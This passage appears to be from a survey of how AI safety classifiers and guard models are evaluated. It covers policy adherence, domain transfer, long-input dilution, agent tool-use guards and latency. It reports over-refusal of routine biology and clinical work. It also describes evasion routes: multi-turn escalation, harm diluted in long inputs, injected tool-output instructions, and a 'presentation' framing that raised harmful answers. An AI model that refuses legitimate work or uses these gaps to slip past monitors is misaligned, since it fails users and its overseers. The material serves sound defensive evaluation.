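Automated judges disagree too. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) applied the scoring classifiers from four safety benchmarks to the same responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was below 0.20 in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the highest value was 0.384. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because one benchmark checks whether a model refused and another looks for hateful language. Even so, a response that fails on one benchmark may easily pass on another.

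Image classifiers have the same problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested QwenGuard-7B, an image guard model that is separate from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. It scored 84.6 out of 100 on the benchmark that belongs with its training data, but 43.6 on another benchmark, UnsafeBench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 57.1 and 41.7 on the same two benchmarks, so QwenGuard's lead fell from 27.5 points to 1.9.

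UnsafeBench differs from QwenGuard's own benchmark in both its images and its rules. To isolate the effect of the rules, Piao and colleagues built a set of 62 image pairs, each with a harmful image and an edited copy without the harmful detail. People labelled the same images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. QwenGuard was given the text of each policy, but it judged only 16% of the images correctly under the most permissive one, which allows every image. Its overall score on the set was 32.8, well below the general-purpose model's 48.7.

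This test is small and harsher than most real policy changes. The researchers made some of the rules deliberately odd, and the strictest policy forbids pictures of a kiss. But the test shows that giving a model a policy can have little effect on its output.

### Do classifiers follow the policy they are given?

Guard models that accept a written policy are the main proposed solution to policy mismatch. Majumdar and colleagues' results for Llama Guard on Bluesky posts were an early sign that they may not solve the problem.

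In a direct test, Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy. The conversations were now allowed, so the verdict should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to apply written policies, did so only 36% of the time.

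The models do make some use of the policy. When the researchers removed its entire text, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models called nearly everything safe. But DynaGuard seems to react more to the presence of a policy and to content that usually breaks rules than to the particular rules it is given. Shuffling the rules, which doesn't change what is allowed, lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The general-purpose model lost about 3 points, and lost none when it reasoned first.

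Writing out reasoning is slow, so Li and colleagues trained their guard model, LPG, to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that produce no text. LPG has to name the rules that a conversation breaks, and its training data avoid repeating the same policy list, which makes it harder to memorise particular rules or their positions. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks, ahead of the other models that accept a policy. However, those benchmarks come from the same sources as some of its training data, and Fomin's results show how much such scores can overstate a classifier's accuracy on data from new sources.

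Piao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, rewarding an image model for verdicts that were correct under the stated policy. The model got much better at recognising harmful images, and its score on UnsafeBench rose from 41.7 to 62.4. But on the test with five policies, the best version scored 49.4, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model without this training. An operator who plans to rely on a written policy can run Li and colleagues' test on its own rules by deleting one rule at a time and checking whether the verdicts change.

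## Do results in one subject area carry over to open conversation?

Developers often build a safety classifier for one kind of harm and test it only on text about that subject. In an open-ended chat product, the same classifier also has to judge recipes, computer code and homework, much of it written by a machine. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, measured how this change affected a self-harm detector built at IBM. It caught 96% of self-harm posts in its own test set, but only 36% of the self-harm items in internal logs of people using language models.

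### How did the self-harm detector fail?

Zhang and Ren trained a self-harm detector on four fifths of a set of 40,000 Reddit posts. Posts from the forum SuicideWatch counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. On the test posts, the detector's false positive rate was 1.8%. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and responses from the logs. Five people had labelled the logs, and Zhang and Ren kept only items on which all five agreed, which probably made the test easier than real use.

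The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 items involved self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms. Zhang and Ren call the detector almost unusable because of false refusals, but misses appear to be the bigger problem. The false positive rate was lower on the logs than in the Reddit test, at 0.4%. Precision dropped from 98% to 30%, but self-harm is so rare in the logs that the recall and false positive rate from the Reddit test would have given a precision of about 20%.

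Zhang and Ren considered two possible causes. One is that language models write differently from people, with fewer emotional cues. The other is that people use language models for far more topics than the two Reddit forums cover.

To test the effect of machine writing, the researchers had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. Machine-style text therefore seems to cause misses rather than false alarms. To check whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning, the researchers converted each post and its paraphrase into lists of numbers and measured their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. More than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8. This check is weak, because one published pair scored 0.91 even though the paraphrase left out the writer's statement that they felt alone. Some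 of the new misses may come from lost content like this.

To test the effect of broader topics, the researchers retrained the detector with harmless material from the logs. They ran the original detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and selected a varied set of its false alarms. One new model learned these as a third class, "neutral", alongside the two kinds of Reddit post. Another had two classes, with the false alarms replacing the teenagers' posts as the harmless examples.

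| Results on the 20,000 log items | Self-harm caught (of 89) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Retrained, three classes | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Retrained, two classes | 85 | 28 | 75% |

Both remedies worked well on the logs. The three-class model missed two more cases and raised ten fewer false alarms, too small a difference to show which remedy is better. It had a clearer advantage on background passages from a separate IBM test set, where it wrongly flagged 0.24% of them, compared with 1.02% for the two-class model. Zhang and Ren warn that a model with more classes needs more careful tuning and may overfit. Both remedies also require people to read and label flagged conversations.

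The sharp fall in misses is odd, because all the added examples were harmless. Shortcut learning is one possible explanation. The original detector could do well by telling two forums apart, and the new examples may have forced it to rely more on signs of self-harm. The experiment can't confirm this, or show that topic breadth was the cause, because the added examples also contained machine-written text. They also came from the same logs as the test items, so the detector might need retraining again for another product.

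Zhang and Ren also tried the retrained models on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, where accuracy was high but precision and recall were low. They blame the low scores on some wrong labels and the small number of self-harm cases in these sets. Their example of a wrong label is a ToxicChat prompt about how to encourage the user's wife to grow past 600 pounds, which annotators marked as self-harm. But Zhang and Ren's own definition of self-harm includes eating disorders, so this looks at least partly like a disagreement about policy.

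### Do general guard models work in specialist fields?

A guard model trained on everyday conversation may miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors.

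Researchers built a test set of 2,275 items on finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and three other language models labelled them. The researchers also trained their own guard model, ExpGuard, partly on material made the same way. The table gives F1 scores for prompts.

| Guard | Average of six public benchmarks | Finance | Medicine | Law |
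|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 0.857 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.946 |
| WildGuard | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.880 |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 0.755 | 0.848 | 0.777 | 0.857 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.789 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.684 | 0.024 | 0.385 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.367 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Not all general guards failed in the specialist fields. WildGuard scored about as well there as on public benchmarks, and Aegis-Guard scored higher. Policy mismatch probably explains most of the near-zero scores of OpenAI's tool. It checks for things like hate, violence and self-harm, while many of the harmful prompts in the specialist test involve fraud or unqualified professional advice.

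Specialist training helped ExpGuard mostly with prompts. Without that training, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.853, close to WildGuard's 0.844. On responses, its F1 fell only from 0.927 to 0.920, so specialist data can't explain much of its large lead over WildGuard, which scored 0.774.

ExpGuard also has an advantage on this test because its specialist training data came from the same process as the test data. Human experts checked only the finance labels, and those experts were co-authors who work in banking. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, a question about how to make a risk-free profit by betting with several bookmakers is marked harmful, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the practice isn't always illegal.

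A second medical test gave nearly the opposite result for two of the same model families. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and wrongly blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical queries, respectively. The gap between the two tests is more likely due to different kinds of harmful questions than to the different model sizes, because a smaller ShieldGemma is unlikely to understand medicine much better than a larger one.

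*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering eight domains, including social media, finance, law, education and cybersecurity. This benchmark is also known as GuardSet-X and is separate from the guard model called PolyGuard. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies, then had language models write examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics.

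The 19 guards tested had very uneven results across domains. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.835 on cybersecurity, 0.585 on finance and 0.053 on rules from the EU's AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) scored 0.904 on finance but 0.638 on code generation. Results also varied within a domain, so a single score for "social media" would hide differences between types of violation. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

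On social media, the guards' average precision was 0.701 and their average recall was 0.479. Kang and colleagues conclude that guards tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms. The guards did miss harm more often, but false alarms were still common. These averages imply that the guards flagged roughly 20% of the harmless items, which made up half of the total. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary posts, which look less like harmful ones.

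One response to such uneven results is to combine specialist guards. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system that sends each conversation to guards trained for particular threats. They report that it detects threats better than strong single guards, including on data from outside its training sources. Any such design is weakest at the routing step, which has to identify the type of threat before a specialist can assess it.

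### Can a classifier tell past self-harm from present danger?

In a mental-health product, most conversations about self-harm are not emergencies. A user may describe an attempt from years ago, worry about a friend, or say they are "drowning in work". In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical psychologists to develop a policy that treats such messages as safe unless they suggest a current risk. The policy separates danger to the user from danger to others because clinicians have different duties in the two cases.

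To build the test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists labelled each user message in 67 of these conversations, seeing only the conversation up to that point. Of the 1,134 messages, 3.7% were unsafe. The researchers trained their MindGuard classifiers on synthetic conversations and compared them with general-purpose safety classifiers whose prompts included the same risk categories.

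At a threshold that catches 95% of unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model flagged 5.4% of safe messages, compared with 8.8% for Llama Guard 3 (8B) and 13.3% for the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model. Smaller versions of the two general guards flagged at least 80% of safe messages. A large general guard can therefore apply a clinical policy fairly well when given the categories, though MindGuard does better. The exact rates are uncertain because the threshold depends on a few of the test set's about 42 unsafe messages.

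Even MindGuard's false positive rate of 5.4% would be disruptive. The conversations average 17 user messages, so it would produce nearly one false alarm per conversation. A chatbot that changes the subject or shows a hotline number each time could discourage people from talking about their past.

Farinhas and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which a patient brings up a crisis partway through. With the language model GLM-4.6 as therapist, adding the smaller MindGuard model reduced the share of crises that received no safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. The best general guard reduced it to about 14%. GLM-4.6 also labelled MindGuard's training data and judged these conversations, which may have favored MindGuard.

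### What did the Ash audit find in real conversations?

The chatbot Ash offers mental-health support to the public. Its chat model can give users crisis resources, such as a hotline number, and a separate classifier can show a banner with similar help. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested the chat model on published test sets and audited 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

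| Data | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, repeated 100 times | Chat model alone | 0.4% of answers harmful, or 10% after the user added "This is for a presentation" |
| SimpleSafetyTests and a set of jailbreaks | Chat model alone | Nearly 100% of responses appropriate |
| 20,000 real conversations | Classifier | 80 confirmed cases missed |
| The same conversations | Classifier and chat model together | 3 confirmed cases without crisis resources |

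The classifier was switched off for the test sets, so these results can't show whether it got worse in real use. SimpleSafetyTests and the jailbreak set were too easy to be informative, since general-purpose models such as GPT-5 also scored nearly 100%.

The audit looked for missed cases in several steps:

1. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 800 conversations.
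2. The researchers set aside the 456 that Ash's classifier had already caught.
3. Two psychologists reviewed the remaining 344, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 80 cases.
4. The researchers checked whether Ash's chat model had offered crisis resources in those cases. It had done so in 77.

The researchers sent conversations from September 2025 to psychologists for review if at least one of four judgments was positive. For December conversations, they required three, because the lower threshold had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle.

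The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the conversations the judge flagged, even if all 456 that it caught were real. The chat model made up for most of the misses. In one conversation, a user devised a code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that contained only the code, but the chat model recognized it and offered help. A test set of explicit messages would not have included this case.

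Stamatis and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, so the denominator includes many conversations that needed no crisis resources. The rate also leaves out cases that the judge missed, so Stamatis and colleagues called it a lower bound in an earlier version of the audit.

Clinicians later read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but six out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit also covers only users who agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who did not.

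### What if routine work resembles misuse?

Biology is difficult for safety classifiers because legitimate work on vaccines and diagnostic tests involves dangerous organisms. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones.

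Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model processed the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The researchers conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request.

The test's design partly produces this result. Routine tasks often contain alarming words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were deliberately written without such words, with the danger hidden in attached data. The results are good evidence that wording matters, but they don't show how often the filters make mistakes in ordinary laboratory work. Wintermute and colleagues also point out that a provider may reasonably choose to refuse some of the routine tasks.

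The providers' systems combine several safeguards, so an outside tester can't tell which one caused a refusal. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, published in August 2026 by the biotechnology software company LatchBio, therefore tests six open guard models separately. LatchBio used 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones, and pasted the data files into the text each guard received.

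Llama Guard 4 flagged 76% of the hazards, more than any other guard, but also 55% of the routine tasks. An NVIDIA guard flagged 12% of the routine tasks but only 9% of the hazards. Five of the six guards flagged a project to control malaria by altering mosquito genes.

The reasons were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Each guard classified every task three times. Llama Guard 4 assigned its weapons category 34 times to routine research but only three times to actual hazards. It labelled most of the hazards it caught as misuse of computer code, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence data. A test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" would count these verdicts as correct, although the guard had probably not detected the actual danger.

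A guard model's general results may be a poor guide to its performance in a specialist field. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the company's guard model, Shieldstral, as matching models up to seven times its size on text safety. In LatchBio's test, Shieldstral was given a written biosecurity policy but still had an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Its average score was higher for routine tasks (0.072) than for hazardous ones (0.005), so changing the threshold could not fix the problem.

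The samples are small, and the task is unusually hard for a guard model. A specialist might need software to find the hazard in a data file, and the guards had none. The misses are therefore weak evidence of how well the guards would recognise a plainly worded dangerous request. The false alarms are more relevant to everyday use, because a biologist could easily send one of the routine tasks to a chatbot.

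### When is a domain-specific score informative?

The harmless items in a test can matter as much as the harmful ones. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. The harmless half covered topics such as appointments, insurance bills and diet. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless messages. On a second set, where the harmless messages came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, it still caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless messages.

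If 2% of messages were crises, precision would be about 72% with the error rates from Verily's own set and 12% with those from the second set. The higher figure may be reasonable for an assistant that books medical appointments, but the lower one is probably closer for a chatbot that people use to talk about their feelings.

A score from one subject area is most informative when the test matches the product in four ways:

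- **Users.** The messages come from the same kinds of people, with similar needs and ways of writing. Psychologists playing patients are a useful substitute, but they may not express distress as real users do.
- **Text.** The test contains the same mixture of prompts, responses, conversations and attached files. A detector for chatbot output needs a test on chatbot output.
- **Policy.** The labels follow the operator's own rules, including its distinction between a sensitive subject and a present danger.
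- **Harmless items.** These come from the product itself and include ordinary messages on unrelated subjects as well as difficult cases close to the line.

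## What happens when conversations grow longer or involve tools?

Most benchmark items are short, but a programmer may paste a whole codebase into a chatbot, and an AI agent can produce hundreds of pages of text in one session. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested activation probes at Google DeepMind meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One simple probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Much of the difference came from how the probe combined its scores.

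### From many token scores to one verdict

A probe gives each token a score, and a pooling rule combines the scores into one number for the whole input. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and there are $n$ tokens, the simplest rule is the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

An attention probe also calculates a number $a_j$ for each token, which determines how much that token counts:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

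A third rule simply takes the highest score, $\max_j s_j$.

Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless tokens score −2, and the system flags any input with a combined score above 0. A user puts a harmful 50-token passage into an otherwise harmless input. The attention probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The last column assumes that each token in an entirely harmless input has a one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others.

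| Input length in tokens | Average | Attention-weighted average | Maximum | Chance that the maximum flags a harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.71 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.70 | 1.08 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −1.97 | −1.45 | 4 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | −2.00 | −1.99 | 4 | over 99.9% |

Averaging the scores misses a harmful passage in a 1,000-token input because the harmless text dilutes it. Weighting the scores by attention helps with shorter inputs, but at 10,000 tokens the harmless text still outweighs the passage. Taking the maximum score never misses the passage, but one stray high score is enough to flag a harmless input, and longer inputs are more likely to contain one.

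As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a rolling-window attention probe, which calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. If the probe used a plain average within each window, one stray token scoring 4 among nine harmless ones would give −1.4 and would not trigger the probe, while the harmful passage would fill the window and score 4. The actual probe weights the tokens, so a stray token with a large weight can still trigger it.

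### What did the Gemini tests find?

The researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs and a small number of multi-turn conversations that included 41 attacks. Each test set differed from the training data in some way. For example, the ordinary requests in the main test were all about coding, but none of those used to set thresholds were. The researchers made long inputs by adding public code to short requests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

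| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, maximum used in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
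| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The results match the example closely. Both averaging methods missed most long attacks, and the maximum caught all of them but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. The rolling-window probe avoided both problems without training on long inputs. It missed fewer long attacks than short ones, perhaps because a longer input has more windows that could score high. But the short and long sets contain different requests, so this comparison is rough.

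Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short inputs. The internal states for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. This matters most to developers who want to try many probe designs.

No single method did best on multi-turn conversations. The attacks in the test set start with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of them as the rolling-window probe, but raised more false alarms on harmless conversations about security. Training on long inputs barely helped with these attacks, so multiple turns seem to pose a separate problem from input length. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because the set seems to have only 61 harmless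 conversations, which would explain why every rate is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the rolling-window probe flagged seven of them and the attention probe two.

Language models can have these problems too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.4% of short attacks but 55.4% of long ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similarly large difference between guard models on multi-turn conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997, while the smallest Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, had 0.695.

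The Gemini tests have important limits. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic, and the long attacks consist of a short harmful request next to a large amount of code. A real user's long input might spread the evidence across many files, which would probably be harder to detect with a ten-token window. The study covers only cyber misuse, and only in requests, not answers. Many of its results have wide error bars, even though the researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Google still found the approach useful enough to deploy probes in Gemini products.

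### How do error weights set a threshold?

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. The first weight is the highest because interrupting people who are doing unrelated work is a serious problem for the product, while occasionally blocking a question about hacking is acceptable.

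One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests, they still put a high value on catching each attack when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, ten points of misses are 10 missed attacks per million requests, while one point of false alarms is about 10,000 interrupted requests. At that prevalence, one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

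The weight given to missed attacks has a large effect. The researchers first set it to 1, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. The change increased the rolling-window probe's false alarms on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7%, but cut its miss rate from 16.7% to 8.6% on short attacks and from 10.0% to 3.0% on long ones. The weight for harmless security questions had less influence. According to the study's list of datasets, the researchers set thresholds using only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so this weight affected how they ranked the finished classifiers but not the thresholds.

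At the same prevalence, only about 1.3% of the rolling-window probe's flags on short requests would be correct, even with the final weights. The study also tests sending the probe's doubtful cases to a more accurate classifier.

### Do guard models dilute harm too?

Harmless text weakens guard models in much the same way. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded harmful and harmless test items with neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guards, counting strict and permissive settings of the same model separately, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 4's recall fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. The average share of harmless items that the guards passed hardly changed.

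To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead of neutral text. From the shortest length to the greatest, average recall fell from 85% to 67.5% with the copies and from 76% to 25% with the neutral text. Length alone therefore lowers recall, but dilution lowers it more. When the researchers used real chatbot conversations as filler instead of Wikipedia text, the average recall of six guards also fell, from 68.7% to 27.3%.

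A simple remedy is to split the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece, and flag the input if any piece is flagged. With the piece size adjusted for the input's length, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.65 to 0.82. However, it requires more computation, and every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. F1 largely hides the added false alarms because about 58% of the test items are harmful. Checking pieces separately would also be a poor way to detect harm that becomes clear only when several parts of a conversation are read together.

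A developer can also train a classifier directly on long material. At Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on about a million labelled passages from long agent sessions, as described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe keeps a small memory that it updates with every token. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the general-purpose language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

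Labelling passages instead of whole sessions made the probe better at locating harm, but a similar probe with one label per session was better at detecting whether a session contained any harm. An operator needs to know where the harm is in order to stop a harmful answer while allowing a harmless one.

Detection still became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, for this probe and for every other method tested. The later passages also had different content, so length may not be the only cause. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe flagged 0.56%. That rate is far below the 5% target because the researchers had set the threshold on harmless examples that were harder to classify.

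The probe's advantage did not carry over to single requests. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer, 75.5%, but wrongly flagged only 2.9%. Kimi K3 and two other language models all did better than the probe when Alfano and colleagues compared the methods across low false positive rates.

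### Does training on chat prepare a classifier for tool use?

AI agents use tools to send emails, edit files or move money. A record of an agent's work contains the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results. An action can be harmful even if none of this text is offensive. For example, an ordinary bank transfer is harmful if the instruction came from a web page instead of the user.

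Pham and colleagues tested chat-trained guards on ATBench, a set of long agent records. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.07. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.10, although it scored between 0.66 and 0.86 on eight standard tests of prompts and responses. A larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.08 on ATBench. PolicyGuard, which was trained to detect policy violations, scored 0.88 on the benchmark for that task but 0.07 on ATBench.

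To improve transfer, the researchers rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a prompt, a response, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They trained the small Qwen3Guard on these versions and rewarded it for representing versions of the same case similarly internally. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 0.10 to 0.66, while its scores on the chat tests fell by an average of only 0.0035. Training on the different formats without this reward raised the ATBench F1 to only 0.43.

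A classifier that flags everything scores an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the cases are harmful, so a score of 0.66 doesn't necessarily show good judgment. The training cases are also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues warn that the results don't guarantee safety with new tools or in real deployments.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) found a smaller gap for Llama Guard 3. It caught 85% of the violations in a hand-built set of tool calls, with 9% false blocks. On material from AgentDojo, a test of agents that encounter injected instructions, it caught 54% (about 19 of 35 injections), with 10% false blocks. The hand-built set already consists of tool calls, so this is not a direct comparison of chat with tool use. The AgentDojo items are only the text of 97 user tasks and the 35 injected instructions, without the surrounding records, so Llama Guard had no information about where any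 instruction came from.

Another of Ray's experiments tested whether classifiers take into account where an instruction comes from. It used 123 pairs of cases with the same action and the same text. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output and was therefore unauthorized. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized case as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter version did so in only 15 pairs and gave identical scores in the other 108, even though it had the information needed to tell the cases apart.

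Agent records can also be too long for some classifiers to process whole. ShieldGemma can process at most 8,192 tokens, so *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, had to test ShieldGemma on separate turns instead of full records. Good results on full records also don't guarantee good results on single actions. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a version of AgentDoG had a higher average F1 than its general-purpose base model when judging full records, but a lower one when judging individual steps. An operator who wants to stop a harmful action before it happens needs a guard that can judge individual steps.

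Tests on stored records also leave out how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks containing injected instructions, with and without a small language model checking each tool call. The checks reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but blocked 78% of all tool calls and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the checks and 5 succeeded only with them. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but a blocked agent can try something else, including another harmful action.

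## What does a fast decision cost in accuracy?

A classifier that checks every step of an agent's work, or every word of a chat reply, has to decide quickly. This can reduce accuracy because the developer may choose a smaller model, or because the classifier may have to judge a reply before it is complete. On published benchmarks, each lowers F1 by only about one to three points. But those benchmarks leave out conditions that make quick decisions harder in a live product, such as busy servers and harm that starts late in a reply.

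### Three meanings of latency

Developers use "latency" for three different things. Compute time is how long one check takes. Added delay is how much longer the user waits for the first output because of the check. The stopping point is how far a harmful reply gets before the system stops it, which determines how much harmful output the user sees.

Suppose a model writes a 500-token reply at 50 tokens a second, and a guard model needs 0.2 seconds per check. The reply is harmful from the first token, and the guard flags it at the first check.

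| What the product does | Wait for the first words | Harmful text shown |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back the whole reply, then checks it | 10.2 s | none |
| Shows the reply as it appears, checks it at the end | almost none | all 500 tokens |
| Shows the reply as it appears, checks every 32 tokens | almost none | 42 tokens |
| Holds back each 32-token piece until it passes | 0.84 s | none |

The compute time per check is the same in every row, so a published compute time is a poor guide to the wait or the exposure. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an approach like the one in the second or third row. In some circumstances, the company runs its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, in parallel with the product. Users get their output quickly, and the system can still intervene if the classifier finds something unsafe. Live video leaves even less time for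 a check, because a new frame is due many times a second.

### Why average speeds mislead

The Artificial Analysis comparison reports each model's average compute time on 450 prompts, 150 from each of its three datasets, using high-end NVIDIA hardware. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't cover long conversations, model responses or checks on unfinished text. It includes network delays only for OpenAI's moderation tool, which was available only through OpenAI's hosted service.

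The testers sent one request at a time, so no request waited behind another. In a live product, requests arrive at random and form queues. The table shows the effect for a single server whose checks take 0.05 seconds on average. It uses a standard queueing model in which both arrivals and check times vary randomly.

| Share of time the server is busy | Average time, including waiting | Slowest 1% take at least |
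|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.05 s | 0.23 s |
| 50% | 0.10 s | 0.46 s |
| 80% | 0.25 s | 1.2 s |
| 95% | 1.0 s | 4.6 s |

Real servers process requests in batches, so the exact numbers will differ, but delays still rise steeply as a server fills up. Long inputs make this worse because they take longer to check and hold up the short ones behind them. The slowest 1% of checks also affect more than 1% of replies when each reply needs several checks. If a reply needs 20 checks and their delays are independent, it has an 18% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%.

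Extra checks can also reduce a system's throughput. A summary on NVIDIA's developer site describes a test of the company's own guardrails, in which the first layer added about half a second on average and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers added little delay and brought detection close to 99%, but by then throughput had fallen from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second.

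### Do smaller models make more mistakes?

On benchmarks, smaller guard models do almost as well as larger ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. When "controversial" is counted as harmful, the smaller model's F1 averages 0.847 on prompts and 0.816 on responses, while the larger model's averages 0.862 and 0.836.

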